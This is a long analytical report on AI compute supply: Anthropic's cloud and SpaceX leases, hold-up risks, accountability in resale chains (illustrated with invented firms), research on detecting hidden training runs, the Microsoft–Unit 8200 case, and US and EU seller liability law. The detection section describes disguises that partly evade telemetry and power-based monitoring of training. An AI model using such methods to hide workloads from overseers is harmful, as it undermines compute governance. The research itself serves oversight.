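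Companies list even remote risks in such documents because investors can sue over undisclosed ones, so the warnings alone are weak evidence that anything has happened. In a report on a leaked draft, relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, the Wall Street Journal was more specific, reporting that Anthropic was having trouble getting enough capacity from the three clouds, which increasingly saw it as a competitor rather than a customer.

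The chip shortage played a part, and rivalry may have too. Almost everyone had trouble getting chips in 2026, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. None of this shows that a supplier held chips back to hurt Anthropic.

The warning about learning is easier to believe. A seller of raw capacity can tell very little about what its chips are doing, but it knows what a tenant has ordered and for when. Google is among the suppliers from which Anthropic has agreed to take between $125 billion and $150 billion of extra TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. Google's planners can work out from such orders roughly how fast Anthropic expects to grow, and Google DeepMind would find that useful. (Anthropic's share sale has now made some of these figures public, so Google's advantage is smaller than it was.)

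### Other chips and its own data centres

Anthropic has tried to make it easier to switch suppliers by writing software that spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that this software took "years of significant investment to build". In the Fennel example, such software would lower the $3.3 million cost of moving, and therefore the most that a supplier could demand in a hold-up.

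But Anthropic can move its work only if another supplier has chips available, so software that runs anywhere is a poor defence during a shortage. It will protect Anthropic better if chip rents keep falling, as they have since November.

The other plan, Anthropic Direct, is for Anthropic to run more of its work in data centres set up for it alone. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects these data centres to provide a growing share of its computing.

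Anthropic would then depend less on rivals and more on other companies. Сизов reports that it worries about data-centre operators with a "limited operating history", which may be less reliable than the hyperscalers. The chip supplier Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and may lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each dollar borrowed grows to about $1.54 after five years. Broadcom has no chatbot to protect, so it lacks the usual motive to cut off Anthropic's supply. But it helps Google design the TPU, so if the leased machines are TPUs, like those in Anthropic's earlier order from Broadcom, Anthropic will still rely on a rival's chip design.

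Much of the replacement capacity is also years away. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can end early or depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027.

### Short leases and long minimums

In the meantime, Anthropic relies on SpaceX under leases that either company can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. These leases divide risk in nearly the opposite way from the cloud contracts.

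| | Short lease that either side can end | Long minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's main risk | Losing the chips before it has others, or paying more to keep them | Paying for capacity it no longer needs |
| Seller's main risk | Empty machines when the tenant leaves | A tenant that cannot pay |
| Who can hold up whom | Either side, depending on who would find a replacement sooner | Mostly the seller, on whatever the contract leaves open |

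Anthropic, the tenant, could lose far more on its commitments to the three clouds than on its contract with SpaceX. After the initial periods, it could leave SpaceX by paying for the notice period, about $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. It owes the clouds up to 30 times as much, whatever happens to its business.

That business could shrink much faster than its bills. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay by use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, which would use up all of Anthropic's revenue if it fell to half its third-quarter pace.

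Short leases avoid this danger but cost more. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic would have broken even if its short-term computing had cost about 11% less. SpaceX probably accounts for most of the short-term spending, since three months at the June rate come to $3.75 billion.

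Anthropic also has to plan for losing the chips. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could have the first block back by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, well before most of Anthropic's new capacity arrives. According to Parameter, Musk wrote that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the machines back if computing became very scarce. Anthropic would find them hardest to replace during such a shortage.

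Long commitments can also put the seller at risk. Anthropic has promised about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a company best known for delivering web pages quickly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the yearly payments equal 39% of Akamai's revenue. The yearly payments promised to Nscale, a neocloud, equal about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Once such a supplier has borrowed money and bought the chips, Anthropic could ask for better terms and threaten a long dispute. The supplier would have a contractual claim to its money, but it might go out of business before the dispute was settled.

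### Musk's right to reclaim the computers

In May 2026, around the time of the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX could also end the lease and take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", according to sensemaker.

It is not known whether the contract contains such a right. The companies' press release did not mention one, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract included one. SpaceX later argued to the SEC that it did not have to file its contracts with Anthropic. Zinner's account of Anthropic's registration statement gives the initial periods and the 90 days' notice for the SpaceX agreements but mentions no clause about harm. That makes such a clause somewhat less likely, but a prospectus summarises contracts and may leave some clauses out.

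Whether the clause exists matters most until the initial periods end. The clause would let SpaceX take back the machines during that time without breaching the contract. Otherwise, Anthropic could sue for breach if SpaceX took them back. From early 2027 SpaceX can give notice for any reason or none, so the clause would only let it take the machines back faster.

The best case for letting a compute seller intervene, whatever one thinks of Musk, is that it could act quickly. If an AI system were helping somebody attack a power grid, 90 days would be far too long, and the company that controls the machines might be able to stop it before any court could.

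Musk's statement, however, leaves out nearly everything that would make such a power a trustworthy safeguard. He did not say who would judge, so the decision would fall to SpaceX, which develops a competing model and may want the chips for itself. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". He changed his mind after talking to its staff, which suggests that he could change it again even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

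The standard is just as vague. "Harm humanity" could mean a model that helps to build a biological weapon, one that puts many people out of work, or one that gives political answers Musk dislikes. Musk did not say how much harm is enough, or whether harm counts when a customer causes it by breaking Anthropic's rules for Claude. He also did not describe any way to appeal. Anthropic could presumably go to court, but its users would lose their service long before a ruling.

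Taking back the machines might not stop the harm either. Anthropic could move the dangerous work to Google, Amazon or Microsoft and cut off harmless customers instead. Only a seller that hosts most of a developer's work, or several sellers acting together, could be sure of stopping it. That much control would be more useful in an emergency, but it would also let a rival do the developer more damage.

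Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg there was an 80% chance that the deal would still exist in two years. His doubts were more about who would be using the provision than about the provision itself.

### Would a supplier gain by cutting off a rival?

There is a common answer to all these worries: a supplier that cut off a large customer would lose more than it gained. It would give up the rent, and if it owned shares in the customer, those would fall too. Cutting off a tenant pays only if

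profit from customers won > rent lost until the chips find a new tenant + (share owned × fall in the tenant's value)

Suppose Quill owns 12% of Fennel and rents chips to it. If Quill cut Fennel off, Fennel would lose $40 million in value, and Quill would earn $10 million from customers who switched to it. But Quill would lose $4.8 million on its shares and, if it took three months to find another tenant, $6.9 million in rent. That $11.7 million loss would exceed the gain, so Quill would keep supplying Fennel. Without the shares, Quill would lose only the rent, so it would profit from cutting Fennel off.

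Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a much stronger reason for restraint than Anthropic's payments do. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A 10% fall would cost it about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments. Those payments equal only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, compared with 4.1% of Alphabet's and 2.1% of Microsoft's. Investment probably gives Microsoft the least reason for restraint, since it promised to invest far less than the other two and also owns part of OpenAI. But all three would lose Claude from their own products and cloud marketplaces, and some of their customers might follow it elsewhere.

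SpaceX, by contrast, has a commitment from Anthropic whose yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. It would also win few customers by shutting Claude out, because Claude's users would more likely turn to OpenAI or Google than to Grok. In May, Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

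The argument fails if the supplier can quickly rent the chips to someone else. If Quill finds a new tenant within a week, it loses only about $0.5 million in rent. Including the loss on its shares, cutting off Fennel then costs Quill $5.3 million and brings in $10 million. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily pass Anthropic's capacity to other customers. A shortage therefore makes the tenant more dependent and also removes much of the supplier's reason not to cut it off. By late November, this danger had shrunk, at least for smaller clusters, because rents were falling and SpaceX was looking for tenants for 50,000 older chips.

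A supplier can also put a tenant at a disadvantage without cutting it off. It might deliver new chips to its own laboratory first, or fix the tenant's software problems last. The supplier still collects rent, so the argument about lost rent does not apply, and a tenant with a long minimum commitment must keep paying unless it can prove a serious breach. Rules on equal treatment are meant to prevent this, but violations are hard to detect.

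The argument also doesn't apply if a supplier expects to gain enough by beating its rival. If Google's directors believed that the best AI developer would eventually win most of the market, they might accept losing many billions on Anthropic to help DeepMind win. Google's stake in Anthropic weakens this incentive, because Google would earn something if Anthropic won. But the stake also gives Google less reason to compete hard with Anthropic on price, which benefits both companies at their customers' expense.

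Small tenants get the least protection. A hyperscaler that refused to renew Fennel's lease would lose little rent, and it would probably own no shares in Fennel. It might also gain little today, since Fennel has few customers to take. But a supplier that wanted to stop a future competitor could do so most easily at this stage, before the start-up had large contracts, wealthy shareholders or a choice of other suppliers.

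## What accountability requires, and where a resale chain breaks it

A compute seller can cut off a tenant to hurt a rival, but also to stop a tenant that is doing harm. When a seller doesn't stop the harm, critics say it should be accountable. They may mean that it helped cause the harm, should pay for it, or should have prevented it. In a resale chain, one of these can be true of a company when the others are not.

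### Accountability, cause, liability and control

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever calls the actor to account, such as a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Unless consequences are possible, whether formal like a fine or informal like bad publicity, the actor is only providing information. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits companies equally well.

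By this definition, transparency alone does not make a compute seller accountable. A seller that publishes yearly figures on misuse is accountable only if somebody can question the figures and penalize it for a bad answer.

Causing harm is also different from being accountable for it. When a customer of Fennel, the invented start-up, used its model to write thousands of false insurance claims, Harrow Capital's chips and the electricity that powered them were both among the causes, but few people would ask the power company to explain itself.

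Legal liability is a duty to compensate somebody or accept a punishment. It often comes with accountability, because a court is a forum, but each can exist without the other. A company can settle a claim without explaining anything. It may also have to justify itself to its staff and shareholders over conduct that no statute forbids.

Control is the power to direct what somebody does, including in advance. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, exercised by making people explain themselves afterwards. Tarn Cloud controls the machines it rents to Quill because it can switch them off. Quill is accountable to Tarn only if it also has to answer Tarn's questions about what happens on those machines.

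### Many hands

Harrow, Ostler, Tarn, Quill and Fennel all contributed to the fraud, which makes it hard to say who should answer for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that the usual solutions, blaming the person at the top or blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped to bring about the result and did so willingly. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, identified four barriers to accountability in computing, including the problem of many hands and the habit of excusing failures as "bugs".

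Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands inside an organisation. The forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member for what the whole group did, or each member for their own part.

Most of these work badly for a resale chain. Nobody can sue or fine the chain, because it is not an organisation. It also has no head, since Harrow owns the chips but cannot give Fennel orders. Making any one company answer for the whole chain could mean punishing Harrow for a fraud by somebody it had never heard of. The remaining option is to judge each company by its own part. Bovens considers this the fairest approach within organisations, but the forum must then find out what each company knew and did.

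### When a seller can fairly answer for a tenant

A compute seller can be held to account for a tenant's conduct only if it could have known about the harm, could have done something about it, and must answer to somebody who can demand an explanation. The first two conditions make it fair to blame the seller, but the blame has no effect unless the third is also met.

"Could have known" has to include what the seller would have found with reasonable effort, or sellers could escape blame by never looking. The hardest question is how much effort is reasonable. If Tarn read all its tenants' data, it would probably discover some crimes, but it would also destroy the confidentiality that tenants pay for. Proposals for mandatory customer checks differ mainly in how much effort they require of sellers.

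The ability to act is also a matter of degree. A seller that can stop a fraudster only by cutting off thousands of innocent users has a much better excuse for hesitating than one that can close only the fraudster's account.

### What each company can see and stop

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what compute sellers know about their tenants, using sellers' privacy policies and interviews with six sellers. A seller of raw capacity, such as Tarn, has the tenant's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined tenant can fake much of this. It also knows how many chips of which type the tenant uses and for how long. The tenant can hardly falsify those figures, because the seller measures them. Sellers also record power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. They do not normally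 inspect or keep the tenant's code and data.

The billing records alone put an upper limit on the size of any model the tenant could have trained:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use

If each of Fennel's 1,500 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they can perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. An American executive order in force from 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Fennel would need more than two years at full speed to reach that threshold, and anyone can work this out without seeing its code. But the limit doesn't show what the chips are used for, and very few of them are needed to write false insurance claims.

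A seller of hosted models, such as Fennel, can also read customers' requests, unless it has promised not to, and refuse individual ones. But it sees only the text, and a description of a burst pipe reads the same whether or not the pipe exists. To detect false reports, Fennel would have to notice that one customer was reporting hundreds of burst pipes.

The table applies this to the whole chain.

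| Company | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow, chip owner | Tarn's identity and lease payments | The whole lease, if the contract allows |
| Ostler, data-centre operator | Power and cooling for the building | Power to some or all of the machines |
| Tarn, compute seller | Quill's identity, payments, chip-hours, power and traffic | Quill's account or some of its machines |
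| Quill, tenant and reseller | Fennel's identity, payments and number of chips | The sublet to Fennel |
| Fennel, model developer | Its customers' identities, requests and replies | One request or one customer |
| Bramley, business customer | Its policyholders and their questions | One policyholder's access |

The further a company is from the end user, the less it knows about how the chips are used and the less precisely it can act, so anything it does affects more people. Heim and colleagues found that, in practice, sellers could easily close a customer's account and commonly did, but in 2024 they could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

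### Recognising training from the outside

Researchers have studied how much more a seller could learn without looking inside a customer's workload. Most of this research is about how to tell whether chips are training a model or running one, because many proposed rules apply only to large training runs.

The simplest method uses counters built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU and taught a program to recognise training. It classified 98.2% of runs correctly. They then devised 20 ways to disguise training, such as mixing it with ordinary requests or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the program on each without giving it any examples of that disguise beforehand. Accuracy averaged 92.2%,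 but on the hardest disguises it was between 43% and 87%.

Even when no one disguised the training jobs, the program mistook about 3% of other jobs for training, which would cause trouble for a seller. Suppose Tarn checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. The program would catch nearly all of the 20, but it would also flag about 30 other jobs, so three out of five alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues had warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high if a seller had to report every alarm to a regulator.

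The counters also report through software, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. Tarn can rely on them if its tenants cannot tamper with that software, but a regulator checking Tarn cannot rely on them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish between training a model, running one and other computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's internal numbers, which does not happen when a finished model answers requests.

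The most effective of the four disguises tested was to train only a small add-on to the model and hide the updates among ordinary requests. The program caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% with an added rule for detecting the dip. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. But all the recordings came from one chip, and a seller would need a probe on every chip it wanted to watch.

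A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second, because the chips need more power to calculate than to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The only one of eight disguises that defeated it was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took roughly two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result.

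These results come from simulated power data in which one main job gets 90% of the computing power. In Ostler's building, Fennel has 1,500 of 8,000 chips, or about 19%, so its rhythm would be much harder to pick out. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. Even if the meter revealed a training run, it could not show whether Tarn, Quill or Fennel was responsible. Resale makes this worse by putting more companies behind the same meter.

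If these three methods work in real data centres, they will make large training runs difficult and expensive to hide. But they would not help against Fennel's fraudster, because they would correctly show that the chips were running a finished model.

### How contracts divide the duties

Contracts can make up for some of what a seller cannot see. Cloud companies call the division of duties between them and their customers "shared responsibility". Heim and colleagues found that at Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, the seller protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer protects its own data, trains its staff and decides who may use its account.

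Despite its name, this arrangement is about keeping intruders out, and it does not settle who answers for harm the customer causes. Subletting also splits the customer's share between two companies. If former employees' accounts stay open, Quill and Fennel may each believe that closing them was the other's job, while Tarn has done everything it promised.

Acceptable-use policies cover harm by customers. Microsoft (2025) says its policy and its code of conduct for AI require customers to keep humans in charge and to control access, and forbid any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law prohibits. It also says its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

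Such rules give the seller grounds to cut off a customer, but they do not by themselves require it to look for violations. Broad wording also lets the seller decide what counts as harm, as Musk's claim over Anthropic's machines did. These rules are at least written down, though, and apply to all customers.

A resale clause could extend Tarn's rules further down the chain. Tarn might allow Quill to sublet only if Quill names its tenants, binds them to Tarn's rules and passes Tarn's questions on to them. If Fennel then broke the rules, Tarn could not sue Fennel, because the two have no contract, but it could enforce the clause against Quill.

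Quill has good reason to resist naming its tenants, because Tarn could offer them chips directly and take Quill's business. A clause requiring Quill to name them would help Tarn answer for its machines, but it would also strengthen Tarn against the resellers that compete with it. Quill could instead give the names to an independent party that revealed them only after a complaint, although somebody would have to pay for this service.

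### When a stranger misuses a tenant's model

In the fraud case, Fennel should answer first. It could see hundreds of similar damage reports from one customer and could have closed the account. The insurers that lost money and Fennel's honest customers could all demand an explanation. Tarn could see only busy chips, and the fraudster's requests would have looked no different from Bramley's.

If one of the insurers traces the false claims to Fennel's model and writes to Tarn with evidence, Tarn then knows about the problem and can ask Quill to make Fennel act. If nothing happens, Tarn can switch off the 1,500 chips, but that would also cut off Bramley's policyholders, including the one with the burst pipe. Tarn should therefore answer for how it handles the complaint, but not for the months before the complaint arrived, when it didn't know about the false claims.

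The case is harder if Fennel has published its model for anyone to download. The fraudster can then run the model on a few chips rented from another seller, and Fennel cannot see the requests or stop them. The other seller can close the account but has no reason to suspect anything. As a result, no supplier both sees the fraud and can stop it. Fennel may still have to justify publishing the model, but that is different from answering for each later use.

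### Capacity sublet twice

Suppose Fennel rents 300 of its 1,500 chips to Sedge, a company that uses them to imitate people's voices for telephone scams. Fennel sees all the requests to its own model, but Sedge is renting raw capacity, so Fennel sees no more of Sedge's work than Tarn sees of Quill's.

An investigator who traces the calls to Ostler's building has to work back through the contracts. Ostler names Tarn, Tarn names Quill, Quill names Fennel, and only Fennel can name Sedge. If any of these companies has gone bankrupt, kept no records or accepted a false name, the trail ends there. When each of *n* companies has usable records with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching the end is

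chance of tracing the user = *p*ⁿ

If four companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping adequate records, the chance that all four do is about 66%. At 70% each, it falls to 24%. The weakest records are probably those of small companies that sublet capacity once and have never had to check a customer.

Subletting also makes it harder to notice a large user. Sedge could rent 3,000 chips by taking 300 from each of ten resellers, and each reseller would see only a small customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid being reported. The scattered chips would be poorly suited to training a large model, but they could still run thousands of scam calls.

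Tarn can switch off Sedge's chips as soon as it knows which ones they are. Tarn, Quill and Fennel could all act, but each lacks the knowledge it needs. The people who received the calls have no contract with any of them. Fennel comes closest to deserving the blame, because it chose Sedge as a customer and was the only one that could have checked Sedge's identity.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A real case shows how little a seller can learn even about a direct customer. The case involves mainly storage, with some AI services, but the limits on what the seller sees are similar.

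On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had been used to help plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it.

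Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

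Microsoft reached this conclusion by examining its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. These records could show how much data the ministry stored, where it was stored and which services the ministry paid for, but not directly what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. Those sources described the contents, and Microsoft's records supported part of their account. Without the journalists, Microsoft would have had little reason to treat a large storage bill as a sign of surveillance.

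Some of its employees may have known more. +972 Magazine reports that Microsoft engineers worked with the unit every day from early 2022, and that managers at the Israeli subsidiary received fairly clear hints about the project. *‘A million calls an hour’*, a Guardian article republished by AURDIP, reports that the documents suggest engineers understood the data would include audio files. Microsoft's spokesperson replied that the company had never been aware of the surveillance. Both accounts could be true if the problem of many hands arose within Microsoft, with engineers knowing about the audio but nobody telling the people responsible for enforcing the terms.

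Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that Microsoft should not have needed the journalists to prompt it, because years of reports by human rights organisations, the United Nations and the press had given it ample reason to check its work for the Israeli authorities more carefully. Microsoft could not have learned from those reports which account held the recordings, but they made it reasonable to expect more effort from Microsoft than from a seller with an unknown customer. Its engineers were also helping to build the system, so Microsoft was in a much better position to ask questions than Tarn would be.

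Microsoft enforced its own terms, but that probably did not end the surveillance. It disabled the services 50 days after the reports appeared. By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Competition among large sellers protects tenants from a dominant supplier, but it also makes it easier for them to escape any one supplier's rules.

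The ministry had to answer to Microsoft, which gave it a chance to show that its use was allowed, reached a judgement and withdrew services. Microsoft's own accountability was weaker. The Palestinians whose calls were recorded had no contract with it. Employees protested, and 60 investors with $80 million in shares had asked it in July to review how it dealt with misuse. Both groups could embarrass the company but not make it hand over documents. Microsoft chose the law firm and decided what to publish. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* gives the findings in a few sentences, without the records behind them. Bovens accepts that a company can voluntarily take on a duty to explain itself, but outsiders then have to settle for the explanation it gives.

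Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the inquiry ended in June 2026 with a promise of tighter controls on work for national security agencies. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing such contracts and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It has also opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. These steps, none of which involves looking at customers' data, should help knowledge inside the company reach the people who can act on it.

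All of this depended on Microsoft dealing directly with the ministry. If the unit had rented the same storage through two resellers, Microsoft's records would have shown a reseller with a large account in the Netherlands. Microsoft's engineers might never have met the unit, and the company would have had to ask the reseller who the customer was.

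## What the law demands of a compute seller

Microsoft withdrew services from Israel's defence ministry without an order from a court or regulator, and the law leaves other compute sellers largely free to make such decisions themselves. As of December 2026, an American seller of ordinary capacity is rarely liable for what its tenants do and has no general duty to find out who they are. European law also protects sellers, but a seller that ignores a well-founded complaint can lose that protection. The strictest American limits concern Chinese companies that use chips in other countries.

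### Twitter v. Taamneh

On 1 January 2017, a gunman from the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives an attacker substantial assistance. The family argued that ISIS had recruited and raised money on the three platforms for years, and that the companies knew this and did too little about it.

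The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company aids a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it. The companies may have known that ISIS used their services, but they had treated it like any other user, and nothing tied those services to the Reina attack. Thomas compared them to phone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls. He also found no general duty to cut off customers found to be using a service illegally.

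The Court considered knowledge and assistance together. A company that gives a great deal of direct help can be liable on weaker evidence of what it knew, but one whose help is remote and routine is liable only if the evidence of intent is strong.

Compute sellers are only partly like Twitter. Anyone could open a Twitter account with little or no screening, whereas SpaceX negotiated each of its large leases, and a seller's engineers may help a big tenant set up its cluster. In *Taamneh*, the Court left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would itself be assistance. The ruling would therefore do little to protect a seller whose engineers tuned a cluster for a tenant they knew to be planning an attack. The invented Tarn Cloud, which only rents out standard machines, would be much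 safer from liability.

### Cox v. Sony

A seller's knowledge matters even less in American copyright law. Cox Communications provides internet access to millions of subscribers, some of whom shared pirated music. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices of infringement from a monitoring firm, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees, while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

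On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a finding that the internet provider Cox was liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement. A provider is liable on that ground "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", according to the ruling as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Stanford Fair Use's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that Cox had done neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses.

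All nine justices agreed on the result, but only seven agreed on the test. According to Schmitz (2026), in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurred only in the judgment. She would have kept other forms of liability for helping an infringer, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

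Suppose a publisher sends Tarn proof that Fennel is training its model on pirated novels. Under the majority's test, Tarn can keep renting out the chips without becoming a contributor to the infringement, because chips have many lawful uses and Tarn never encouraged the copying. Fennel can still be liable for its own copying, but American copyright law does not make Tarn liable for how it handles the complaint.

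Copyright owners can also sue for vicarious liability, which applies to a company that could have stopped an infringement and profited directly from it. The appeals court in *Cox* had already rejected that claim because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they pirated music. A tenant with a long reservation also pays the same whatever it runs. A seller that charges by the hour is slightly more exposed to this claim, because it earns more when an infringing job runs longer.

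The two rulings do not give sellers general immunity, because *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute and *Cox* concerns copyright. State courts decide most fraud and negligence claims under their own law and need not follow the Supreme Court's reasoning. American courts have generally been reluctant to hold a company responsible for the acts of another company it doesn't control, so a seller would probably win most such cases. But a seller that kept helping a fraudster after receiving proof of the fraud would run a real risk of liability.

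### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives complaints much more weight. It offers protection from liability to companies that store information at a customer's request. The Act calls this hosting, and its preamble lists cloud computing as an example. A host is not liable for illegal content or activity it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access to it.

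Under the Act, a host loses its protection against criminal liability only if it has actual knowledge of the illegality, but for damages claims it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A complaint gives the host actual knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A letter with copies of 300 identical insurance claims might meet that test, but a bare accusation of fraud would not.

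EU governments may not require hosts to monitor everything their customers store. But hosts must provide a way to submit complaints, and must tell the authorities if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

A seller that loses the hosting exemption is not automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove a wrong under the law of a member state, and if that law does not hold sellers responsible for their tenants' fraud, the seller is not liable for it.

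It is also unclear how well the exemption fits raw computing capacity. Tarn stores its tenants' files, which is plainly hosting, but it mainly sells computation. A social network can delete a single post, whereas Tarn may be able to stop an illegal activity only by switching off a tenant's machines. A court would have to decide whether acting quickly requires a shutdown even when most of the tenant's users are innocent.

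### The American proposal on customer identification

The US government has tried to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2021, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide where they came from. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report large training runs. The department published a proposal covering both requirements in January 2024.

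Under the proposal, an American company renting out computing infrastructure would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to identify the people who ultimately owned the customer. It would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. It would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

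The proposal would have required an American seller to make sure its foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to end its relationship with any that did not. It would have placed no duty on a foreign neocloud with its own chips, so a customer who wanted to stay anonymous could have rented from one of those.

Public comment on the proposal closed in April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the legal basis for requiring reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the customer identification requirement. Until it does, sellers have no duty under the proposal.

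Two narrower sets of rules still give some sellers a reason to check who their customers are. One is American sanctions law, which forbids dealings with listed people and companies. The government can fine a seller even if it didn't know its customer was listed, so most sellers compare customers' names with the lists. This catches a sanctioned company that gives its real name but does little against one that rents through a reseller.

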